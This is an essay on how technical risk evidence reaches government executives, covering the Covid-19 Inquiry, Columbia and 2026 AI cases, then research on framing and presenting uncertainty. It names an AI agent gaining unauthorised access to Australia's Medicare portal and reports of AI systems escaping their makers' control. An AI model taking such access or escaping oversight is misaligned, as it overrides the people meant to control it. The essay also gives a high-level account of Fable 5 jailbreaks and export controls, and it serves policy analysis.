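The specialists had trouble understanding the government, too. John Edmunds, one of the modellers, said his group had been slow to study lockdowns in detail in early March 2020 because it was unclear whether ministers would accept them. Vallance complained that officials asked for more detail than the evidence could support. In Northern Ireland, Arlene Foster, then first minister, thought elected leaders should have had more access to minutes and dissenting views, but Hallett found no evidence that they had asked for the papers.

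It is harder to say how much damage the literacy gap did. Hallett concluded that the response was often "too little, too late" (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). Modelling cited in the report suggests that a mandatory lockdown on or just after 16 March 2020 would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave (Civil Service World, *Covid Inquiry*). Those deaths cannot all be blamed on ministers' failure to understand technical evidence, because the scientists had not finished modelling a lockdown, early data were poor, and the Inquiry also found that a toxic culture at the centre of government hindered both advice and decisions (Markson, *Covid Inquiry*, 2025).

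The report's remedies deal more with the supply of advice than with ministers' ability to use it. Hallett's first three numbered recommendations would make Northern Ireland's chief medical officer independent, invite the devolved governments to SAGE from the outset of an emergency and create a register of experts. She also proposed a short training module on core scientific and modelling concepts, but in the body of the chapter rather than as a numbered recommendation. The UK government replied in March 2026 that it broadly agreed with her recommendations and would act on all of them, but that commitment may not cover the training.

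Under Hallett's proposal, officials would prepare the module in advance and teach it at the start of an emergency, so that it would be fresh in ministers' minds and clearly relevant. But ministers have the least time to learn in the first weeks of a crisis, when they face some of the most important decisions, as they did in March 2020. A minister who already knew the difference between a scenario and a forecast could spend the teaching time on those decisions.

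### What inquiries can miss

All four inquiries began after a disaster, so the investigators already knew which warning mattered. The people in charge had to pick it out from many others beforehand. At the time of Columbia's last flight, NASA's list of hazards had 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and managers had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. Foam was one of thousands of concerns, and managers could not have stopped the programme whenever an engineer was worried and still launched the shuttle.

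Hallett acknowledged that ministers faced "unenviable choices", often with no good outcome available. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board warned against investigations that blame only the last step in a complex process. An executive's decision is usually the last step, and because it is signed and dated, it is much easier to find than the meeting years earlier at which everyone got used to a fault.

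A more basic problem is that nobody holds an inquiry when things go well. Suppose executives misread technical advice in half of all major decisions, and the misreading makes no difference to the results. An investigator who studied only disasters would still find misreading in half of them, and could easily mistake it for a cause. To avoid this mistake, the investigator would need to know how often executives also misread the advice when their decisions turned out well.

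The Columbia board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for launches checked by the Aerospace Corporation, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The corporation is a non-profit that independently checks the US Air Force's rockets. It follows each launch from the design requirements to the analysis afterwards, and is free of schedule and cost pressures. The board credited these checks for the lower failure rate, though military and commercial rockets may also differ in design and budget. None of the four inquiries reported a similar comparison between executives who understood their advice and those who did not.

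## How AI risk information reached governments in 2025 and 2026

Decisions about AI are less well documented than the shuttle accidents or the pandemic. The record consists mostly of company statements and news reports based on anonymous officials, who often contradict one another. But reporters have reconstructed most of the steps in one decision, from a technical finding to a cabinet member's signature.

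### From a phone call to an export control

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners because it is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 had extra safeguards against such uses, but researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards, and told Anthropic.

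*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that news of the jailbreak reached the government almost by accident. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. The next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Just after 5 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring government approval before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners living in the US, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone.

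The order therefore came about a day after Jassy's call, and Bessent received the warning as a spoken summary from a chief executive. Herrera and Nolan do not say whether Bessent or Lutnick read the researchers' report. By Goldman's test of interests, Jassy was a fairly credible messenger, because Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from the warning. But Bessent could not judge from Jassy's credibility how dangerous the jailbreak was.

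The main dispute was over how much the jailbreak would help an attacker. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that the jailbreak had led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. When Anthropic tested other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, an attacker would have gained very little from the jailbreak. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gave a far more alarming account, in which Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities.

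An executive with no technical training could have asked what an attacker could do with the jailbroken model that they couldn't do with another one. Reviewers could then have given the same prompts to older models. Anthropic argued on the Friday that other models could produce the same results, according to a source familiar with the company. But the officials had little time to get the claim checked independently, and it came from the company with the most to lose. They may have understood the argument and still had no independent evidence for it.

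Accounts of the preceding hours also conflict. The source close to Anthropic described a sudden ultimatum. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* reported that administration officials told the Wall Street Journal they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model voluntarily. Senior officials called the controls a last resort, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). It is unclear whether Amazon was acting on its own initiative, because one of Politico's sources said the government had asked for its feedback.

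The government may have had other reasons to act. Financial Express cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, though the basis for their suspicion was unclear. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised this with the company. Good evidence for this suspicion would make the order much easier to defend, but the public cannot tell whether officials had any.

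The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, had also been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite. Anthropic had given about 50 more organisations access to Mythos than the government had approved, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The company was also in a long dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. The jailbreak may have prompted the order without being the main reason for it, in which case a clearer technical summary would have changed little.

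The controls lasted 18 days. By 30 June Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Lutnick listed what Anthropic had agreed to in return for the lifting of the controls, including cooperating on protocols for future models and reporting any malicious activity to the government. He could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its commitments. Each side got something it wanted, so the settlement doesn't show who had been right about the danger.

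Anthropic concluded that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. It proposed scoring each one on four criteria: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A score would help an executive who hears only that somebody has "jailbroken" a model. However, Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and developers have an interest in low scores. A government would do better to have its own specialists score jailbreaks.

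### The federal testing centre

The US government already employed specialists who could have made the comparison. They worked at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models before their release and is part of Lutnick's Commerce Department. In the autumn the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

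Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and that its head at the time, Chris Fall, received a briefing on the model's capabilities. The tests apparently had little influence on the decision. Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among people close to the president, including Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and the investor David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump. Wiles is a political strategist who had not usually dealt with AI policy day to day, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), but she was receptive to Bessent's worries about the financial system. A literacy gap separated these people from the centre's staff, but the more immediate problem is that the decision largely bypassed the staff.

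The centre was in a weak position to insist. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Fall replaced him and resigned after a few months. In June officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Without those assessments, outsiders have difficulty checking claims about the centre's work. Anthropic, for example, wrote that CAISI researchers agreed the company's safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but there was no current CAISI report to compare with this claim.

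By November the centre still had no permanent leader and was not publishing its research, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The head of its parent institute was also its acting director. Its budget is $10 million a year. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* says it received the same amount in each of the previous two fiscal years. AP says this is about an eighth of the budget of AISI, its British counterpart. Transformer also counts a loan, which brings the centre's funds to $15 million this year, and says AISI has almost six times as much. The two comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

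Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told a House committee in July that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources" and that it was hard to recruit testers who could earn far more elsewhere. Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of a bill to establish the centre in law, thought it would eventually need about $100 million a year. The bill provided $20 million because a House procedural rule stopped the committee from going higher.

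Two former officials told AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had relayed a report in The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move there and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leadership needed to be closer to where AI decisions were made.

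Critics fear that politics will influence the centre's findings, and that officials may alter or mute them to please the technology industry. Others told AP that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The Fable 5 episode supports the second argument, because the specialists had little say while they were at a distance. But the centre's staff may find it harder to report a result that counts against a policy if they depend on officials who already favour it. The centre could brief the White House directly without giving it control over the findings. If the centre could publish again, at least in summary, outsiders would have some chance of noticing when direct briefing had led to White House control.

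### A confidential framework

The order that led officials to silence the centre was meant to improve the government's access to evidence. Trump signed it on 2 June, ten days before the export controls. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting Cairncross, Kratsios and others. Participating developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

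This process keeps the executive close to the technical reviewers, because the NSA's director heads an agency with its own cyber specialists. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres do not rely on money from AI developers, but the ones it names work for the Defense Department, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

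The White House finalised the framework by the beginning of August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. There are good reasons to keep some of it secret, since detailed tests could help attackers, and a developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass them. But these reasons apply much less to the standards a model has to meet, or to the fact that a review took place. Neither the government nor the companies have to disclose results, or even whether a company took part. Sam Altman said OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". The public cannot tell from this whether the reviewers found anything serious, or whether their findings reached anyone above them.

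In an earlier case in June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, Sobhan reported. According to Transformer, the administration later approved the model, and CAISI was only peripherally involved. Neither account mentions a test result that led to the request.

### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and posted on X that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. AP reports that Trump then made a series of policy changes. The post may not have caused these changes, since there had also been alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. If it did, Coxon's resignation and post influenced the president more visibly than the test results from his own government's centre did.

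Leading AI companies promised to police themselves under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact that Trump called "morally binding". The administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies, so the accord gives government executives no obvious new way to learn when something has gone wrong.

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026, might change how AI risk information reaches the US government. It will review how the government learns about breaches, hacks and other incidents. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the force also has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, which puts the deadline at the start of February 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, which reports to the president and Wiles.

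Clayton has no background in the technology industry, as AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) noted. He is a corporate lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* adds that he helped set up his law firm's cybersecurity practice. This experience gives him what Collins and Evans call "referred" expertise, which should help him more in judging companies than in judging tests.

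Officials' motives may be a bigger concern than their technical skill. Trump gave the force the job of keeping the US ahead in AI as well as protecting Americans, and Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". He argued that being first would make the other risks easier to manage. He may be right, but this view gives him a reason to welcome reassuring evidence. Trump has separately commissioned a report on risks from his council of science and technology advisers, co-chaired by Sacks, who has warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models.

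### What American law allows

The June order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence or any requirement for government approval before a model's release. Yet ten days later the Commerce Department used its export powers to much the same effect on two models. The Spokesman-Review's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* called the measure unprecedented.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". It relied on powers that were not designed for publicly accessible AI systems, particularly ones that people use over the internet without receiving the software. Courts have also treated published computer code as protected speech. Anthropic and the government settled before a court could rule on these arguments, so the next executive who wants to stop a model cannot be sure that this power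 would survive a legal challenge.

A bill introduced on 10 November would make the reviews compulsory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to the most capable models before release, and information about their training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days to examine a model for chemical, biological, radiological and cyberattack risks, and could extend the review by another 30. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed the deadline. This protects companies from endless delay, but a dangerous model could be released because the NSA lacked the staff to review it in time.

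Its prospects are uncertain. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. They had not yet agreed on what form their AI policy work would take.

### The United Kingdom

AISI publicised a weakness in Fable 5 before Amazon did. On the day of the model's release, Xander Davies, the head of AISI's red team, posted on X that his colleagues had developed a jailbreak within a few hours of getting access (SiliconANGLE, 2026). After two more days of testing, they had extended it so that the model would sometimes carry out several steps of a malicious task. Davies described this as substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. It was not clear whether the finding influenced the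 American order.

British ministers have a short route to such findings. Transformer notes that AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and that its interim director was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency. AISI also contributes to regulators' work and has a partnership with the National Cyber Security Centre. News of a model as prominent as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected companies in April, probably reached the prime minister's office quickly. But this is an inference from people's job titles, which do not show what ministers heard or what they did about it.

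AISI's findings clearly reach developers. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic released with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. The British case also suggests that an institute can be close to the head of government and still speak openly about risks, since Leung advises the prime minister while her colleagues report weaknesses openly.

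However, AISI has no regulatory powers, so it cannot stop a release. In June the American government restricted Fable 5, and British users lost access along with everyone else. A British minister could have had excellent advice from AISI that week and still had no part in the decision.

### Australia

The Australian government had to wait for OpenAI to tell it that one of the company's AI agents had gained access to a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, gained access in June 2026. OpenAI knew about it in August, and the government received a report on 10 September, 72 to 101 days after the access and at least ten days after OpenAI knew.

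The minister's technical knowledge could not have shortened this delay. Unless someone else in government had noticed the access, nobody could have decided whether to close the portal, warn patients or demand an explanation. Amazon's warning about Fable 5 reached a cabinet member within two days of the model's release, perhaps only because Amazon's chief executive happened to have a call booked. Governments that want prompt warnings need a reporting deadline so that they don't have to rely on a company's goodwill or on luck.

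### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

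The European Commission has its own specialist staff in the AI Office, and a board of member state representatives advises it. A scientific panel of experts, who must be independent of AI developers, can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The panel must give the facts and its reasons in writing. The Commission, as the EU's executive, then decides whether to use its powers.

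This route is more orderly than Jassy's phone call and leaves a document that others can examine, but it would probably be slower. The panel also can't issue an alert until it has seen enough to suspect a problem, which is difficult if the evidence comes from a classified American test or is held inside a company.

The Commission had none of these enforcement powers in June. When Fable 5 went offline, the Commission said that it was assessing Anthropic's statement and talking to allies, and that the episode underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty, The Spokesman-Review reported. Its response does not show whether it had its own test results.

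### What limited executives

The cases can be sorted by the main obstacle to a well-informed decision, though in some the evidence allows only a guess.

| Case | Most likely limit | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| US controls on Fable 5 | Access to independent evidence, and political choice | Whether officials had evidence of Chinese use |
| US request to limit GPT-5.6 | Unknown | Which finding, if any, prompted it |
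| Work of the US testing centre | Political choice; reviewers' independence is now also in doubt | What its tests found |
| UK finding on Fable 5 | Political choice, since AISI has no power to restrict a model | What ministers heard |
| Access to the Medicare portal in Australia | Access to evidence | Whether earlier notice would have changed the response |
| European Commission's reaction in June | Access to evidence, and no enforcement powers yet | Whether it had its own test results |

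The table does not cover how well officials understood the information, but this may still have mattered. The Covid-19 Inquiry could show that ministers struggled with graphs because it had Vallance's private notes and sworn testimony. The accounts of these AI cases contain no comparable evidence, and an official who misunderstood a briefing is unlikely to tell a reporter.

The best sign of a misunderstanding comes from the negotiations over Fable 5. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials insisted on safeguards nobody could bypass. Many security experts believe that every current model can be jailbroken in some way and that there is no known fix, so the officials were asking for something no developer could deliver. They may not have known this, or they may have made the demand anyway to strengthen their position. Two weeks later they accepted a classifier that blocked one technique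 in more than 99% of cases, which fits either explanation.

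## Trials of ways to word and display risk

Anthropic reported that its new classifier for Fable 5 blocked Amazon's jailbreak in more than 99% of cases. It could have described the same result by saying that fewer than one attempt in 100 got through, which a minister may find more worrying. Framing is the choice to state a fact as a gain or as a loss.

Barrett and colleagues' 2025 advice on presenting safety cases to executives includes describing risks negatively, using pictures where possible and showing some risks as probability curves. They did not test these recommendations themselves. They relied on research from medicine, climate science and intelligence, some of which supports the recommendations less well than they suggest.

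### Positive and negative framing

Barrett and colleagues would tell an executive that a harm will happen 10% of the time rather than that it won't happen 90% of the time, because they think positive framing may encourage risk-taking. As an example, they say patients are more likely to accept a drug if told it has a 90% chance of no side effects.

The study they cite is *Informing Patients* by Peters, Hart and Fraenkel (2011), in which 298 people recruited online rated the risk of an imaginary medication. The researchers described the side effects positively, negatively or both ways, and gave the figures as percentages or frequencies. Slides by Peters (2014), *From package to protection*, show two versions: "10% of patients get a bad blistering rash" and "10 out of every 100 patients get a bad blistering rash".

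People who read the positive description thought the drug less risky than people who read the negative one. Those who read both rated the risk in between. The study shows that framing changes how risky something seems, but it does not show that framing changes what people do. The participants were not patients, and Peters and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to patients' behaviour.

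Framing affected numerate and less numerate people alike, so skill with numbers may not protect an executive from it. Highly numerate people rated the drug about equally risky whether they saw percentages or frequencies, but less numerate people thought it less risky when they saw percentages. A reviewer who writes "10%" rather than "10 out of 100" for a minister who struggles with numbers may therefore make the risk seem smaller.

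A negative description of a risk is no more accurate than a positive one. *Can Positive Framing Reduce Nocebo Side Effects?* reviews research on side effects that people experience because they expect them. The review found only one study that compared people's estimates of the risk with the true figure. People overestimated the risk under both framings, but those who read the positive description came closer.

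Choosing the more alarming description also influences the executive, whose job is to weigh the risk against the benefits, and it may not lead to a safer choice. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, a systematic review, includes an experiment with two treatments, one more effective but more toxic than the other. Negative framing made the more effective treatment less attractive than positive or mixed framing did. Similarly, an AI company could use negative framing against a restriction by listing what hospitals and schools would lose if the government withdrew a model.

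An alternative is to give both descriptions, which Plus Magazine's *Understanding uncertainty* recommends because framing inevitably influences perception. A reviewer could write, "Out of 100 attempts, the classifier would stop 99 and let one through." This doesn't guarantee that readers will judge the risk correctly, since nobody has shown that the middle rating in the experiment by Peters and colleagues was the right one. But the reviewer doesn't have to choose which way to influence the reader, which is a good reason to prefer this approach to the advice of Barrett and colleagues.

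### Words and numbers

A reviewer can call a harm "unlikely" instead of giving a number, but people differ considerably in what they take such words to mean. Many organisations therefore publish lexicons that assign a range of probabilities to each phrase, but these ranges differ between lexicons. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%, while in American intelligence reports it can mean as little as 80%.

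Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built lexicons of probability phrases from evidence of what people already understood the phrases to mean. In the climate study, according to Ho's supplement, they divided the scale from 0 to 100% into four ranges and matched each to a phrase to maximize agreement between writers and readers. A second study used a similar method with intelligence analysts of varying experience. People understood the new lexicons better than those of the IPCC, the US National Intelligence Council and the UK's Defence Intelligence.

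Better lexicons would help with ordinary risks, but they are too coarse for catastrophic ones. A lexicon with only four phrases puts a 1 in 1,000 chance and a 1 in 10 million chance in the same lowest range, though the first is 10,000 times as likely. An executive who has to apply a threshold as low as 1 in 10 million per year needs the probability stated as a number.

Words can also exaggerate small risks. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, another systematic review, describes a study of 120 patients taking statins, which lower cholesterol. Some read a word for the frequency of a side effect and others read the equivalent number, then all estimated the risk:

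| Word | Average estimate from the word | Average estimate from the number |
|---|---|---|
| "Common" | 34.2% | 8.1% |
| "Rare" | 18.0% | 2.1% |

In EU medicine leaflets, "rare" means fewer than one patient in 1,000. Patients who saw a number still overestimated the risk of the rare side effect, but by much less than those who saw only the word.

Many intelligence professionals have resisted expressing likelihood as numbers because they fear that decision-makers will mistake a guess for a measurement. In 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages for likelihood. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested whether numbers make decision-makers bolder.

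Researchers recruited 208 officials, mostly military officers, at the National War College in Washington. The officials read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to aid local forces, and rated their support for each on a seven-point scale. Some read probabilities as phrases such as "likely", and others read equivalent percentages such as 65%. The researchers also gave the same scenarios to 1,458 members of the American public, and one version of the hostage rescue to 199 officials on another military course.

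In that version, analysts thought it either "likely" or "65% likely" that the hostages were at the suspected location. Giving the percentage instead of the word reduced support for the rescue by 0.92 points among the War College officials, 0.81 among the other officials and 0.98 among the public. It also raised average support for waiting for more information from 3.14 to 4.11 among officials on the second course.

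The effect was less general than these figures suggest. Over all three scenarios, percentages lowered support among the public by 0.45 points, but among the War College officials by only 0.10, which could easily be due to chance. The hostage version was the only one of nine in which their result was statistically significant. If percentages made no difference, the chance of getting at least one such result in nine independent comparisons would be

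1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.37

so the War College result would be weak on its own. That the other two samples showed nearly the same drop makes a fluke much less likely. The experiment is good evidence against the fear that numbers make officials reckless, and weaker evidence that numbers generally make them cautious.

A number may correct an exaggerated impression. Someone who reads "likely" may imagine a chance well above 65% and underestimate the chance that the hostages are somewhere else. This could also explain an apparently opposite result in medicine. *Presenting numeric information with percentages and descriptive risk labels* (Sinayev, Peters and colleagues, 2015) mentions earlier research in which numbers for side effects made people more willing to take a drug. If "common" makes a side effect sound more frequent than it is, the true figure will be reassuring.

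Numbers seem to cause more problems for the people who write estimates than for those who read them. In a second experiment by Friedman and colleagues, participants judged the chances that statements were true, such as that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. They already tended to express too much certainty, and using percentages made this worse, particularly among the least accurate participants. A technical reviewer could therefore give an executive a number that is clear but expresses too much certainty.

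Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgements of probability. An agency could easily give its reviewers this training, but improvement on questions about foreign affairs may not carry over to judging whether an AI system will evade its monitoring.

### Probability and confidence

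A reviewer may need to tell an executive both how likely a harm is and how well supported that estimate is. The IPCC uses a likelihood scale for the probability of an outcome and a confidence scale for the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. British intelligence also separates the two, using a "Probability Yardstick" for likelihood and separate "Analytical Confidence Ratings", according to the UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* (2025).

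Barrett and colleagues based their proposed summary chart on Scott Janzwood's 2020 paper about how the IPCC's special reports used the likelihood and confidence scales. Janzwood studied writers, so the paper cannot show whether a policymaker who reads "likely, medium confidence" understands it. Duke (2023), in *Probability and confidence*, warns that decision-makers may misinterpret how probability and confidence are related in intelligence reports.

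It is easy to confuse confidence with probability. People say "I'm confident it will rain" when they mean that rain is probable, and survey researchers often ask how "confident" someone is in an answer to learn how likely they think it is to be right. High probability and high confidence also tend to go together, because good evidence often leads to a firm conclusion. The official definitions overlap too. The National Intelligence University (2024), which trains American intelligence officers, acknowledges that the same factors matter for both and that agencies define confidence levels differently.

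*Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) shows that the same probability can rest on very different grounds. A 50% election forecast could come from someone who has carefully studied a close race or from someone who knows nothing about the candidates.

They also describe a case in which a president used the distinction between probability and confidence. In 2007 Michael Hayden, the director of the CIA, briefed George W. Bush about a suspected nuclear reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. By Hayden's account, analysts were virtually certain that the reactor was part of a weapons programme, but they had found no other part of the programme, so they could report that judgement only with low confidence. Bush decided not to strike because his policy required an imminent threat, and a low-confidence estimate could not justify claiming one. A briefing that gave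 only the probability might have led to a different decision.

"Low confidence" still doesn't explain what is wrong with an estimate. Friedman and Zeckhauser propose replacing the single grade with three pieces of information:

- Reliability of the evidence: how much the estimate depends on facts about this case, and how much on what the analyst already believed.
- Range of reasonable opinion: how far apart sensible estimates could be.
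- Responsiveness to new information: how much further study might change the estimate.

The 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden shows why the range of estimates matters. KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014) reports that the CIA's deputy director put the chance that bin Laden was in the compound at 60%, while other analysts put it at 40%. President Obama afterwards described the odds as "55-45", and in other accounts he treated them as a coin flip. An average of 50% would have summarized the two estimates fairly but hidden the disagreement.

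In an experiment with national security officials from the War College, Friedman and Zeckhauser found that each of the three pieces of information separately affected how participants judged a decision. Officials can evidently use these distinctions when someone spells them out. The third, how much new information could change an estimate, would be particularly useful for AI. An executive has a reason to delay a release if two more weeks of testing could greatly change the estimate, but has little to gain from waiting if even years of testing would hardly change it.

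Intelligence agencies usually grade confidence as low, moderate or high, so this result does not show that officials would understand confidence expressed as a percentage, such as the 17% in the cyber case.

### Charts

Barrett and colleagues call clear, concise and visual information the most effective way to communicate confidence, and would use words and numbers to clarify the picture. They cite Spiegelhalter's (2017) review, *Risk and uncertainty communication*, on combining words, numbers and graphics. Craig (2025), in *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures*, a review of earlier reviews, reports that bar charts and icon arrays improve people's understanding of risk. An icon array might show a 10% risk as 100 small figures with ten coloured in. In Yu and Opfer's tests, people also read data more accurately from number lines than from a table.

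*Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70* compared ways of presenting survival rates and side effects for breast cancer treatment. The women understood well-designed charts no better than well-structured text. Those with low health literacy, who are less able to understand and use health information, understood the survival rates less well whichever format they saw. *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*, a systematic review of health research, reached the conclusion in its title, so a ministry has little reason to pay for an elaborate dashboard.

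People can also like a format without understanding it. One of the Dutch charts showed the probabilities of side effects but did not describe them. Women with low health literacy felt better informed by this chart than women with high health literacy did, perhaps because they did not notice what was missing. But in a study of 187 people, described in the review of medicine leaflets, plain frequencies made readers both more satisfied and more accurate than words did. An executive's approval of a chart is therefore poor evidence that the executive understood it.

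Probability curves need more caution than bar charts. Barrett and colleagues cite Duke for the claim that people find such curves more desirable than words or numbers, but this preference does not show that people understand the curves. Good results for bar charts and icon arrays do not carry over to curves, because people read curves differently.

Suppose a curve shows possible losses from a cyberattack, with small losses on the left and large ones on the right. The height of the curve at $1 billion is not the probability of losing $1 billion. To find the chance of losing more than that, the reader has to judge the area under the curve to the right of $1 billion:

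P(loss > $1 billion) = area to the right of $1 billion ÷ total area

Less numerate readers would probably find this graph harder to understand than a sentence that gives the chance. For very small risks, even a statistician couldn't read the chance from the graph. If the area under the curve were 100 square centimetres, a one in ten million chance would take up a thousandth of a square millimetre.

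Barrett and colleagues suggest defining unacceptable risk as more than a certain chance of losing more than a certain sum. An executive who applies that definition needs only one number from the curve, the chance of losing more than that sum, although the curve also shows whether the worst losses are slightly or enormously above it. They also acknowledge that their analysis of the cyber case could not produce such a curve, so drawing one would suggest knowledge that nobody has.

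Charts are also subject to framing. A pie chart can emphasise the people who get cancer or the people who don't, as Plus Magazine points out. Changing the scale of a column chart can make the same difference look trivial or alarming.

### Does admitting uncertainty lower trust?

Reviewers may fear that an executive will stop trusting them if they admit how much they do not know. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this fear in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website.

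In the first experiment, people read a figure for British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group saw only the figure, another also saw a range, and a third read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". They then rated their trust on a seven-point scale:

| What people read | Trust in the figure | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
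| Figure only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure and verbal warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range had no statistically significant effect on trust in the figures or in their source, while the verbal warning lowered both. When the researchers combined the four online experiments, ranges slightly reduced trust in the figures, by 0.15 standard deviations, but not trust in the source. Verbal warnings reduced trust in the figures by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21.

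It is reasonable for people to trust a figure slightly less when they learn it is uncertain. A larger loss of trust in the people who admitted the uncertainty would be a problem, because it would give reviewers a reason to hide their doubts. The researchers found little sign of such a loss when the uncertainty was given as a range, even for immigration, on which British opinion is divided. People's views on immigration affected how much they trusted the figures, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

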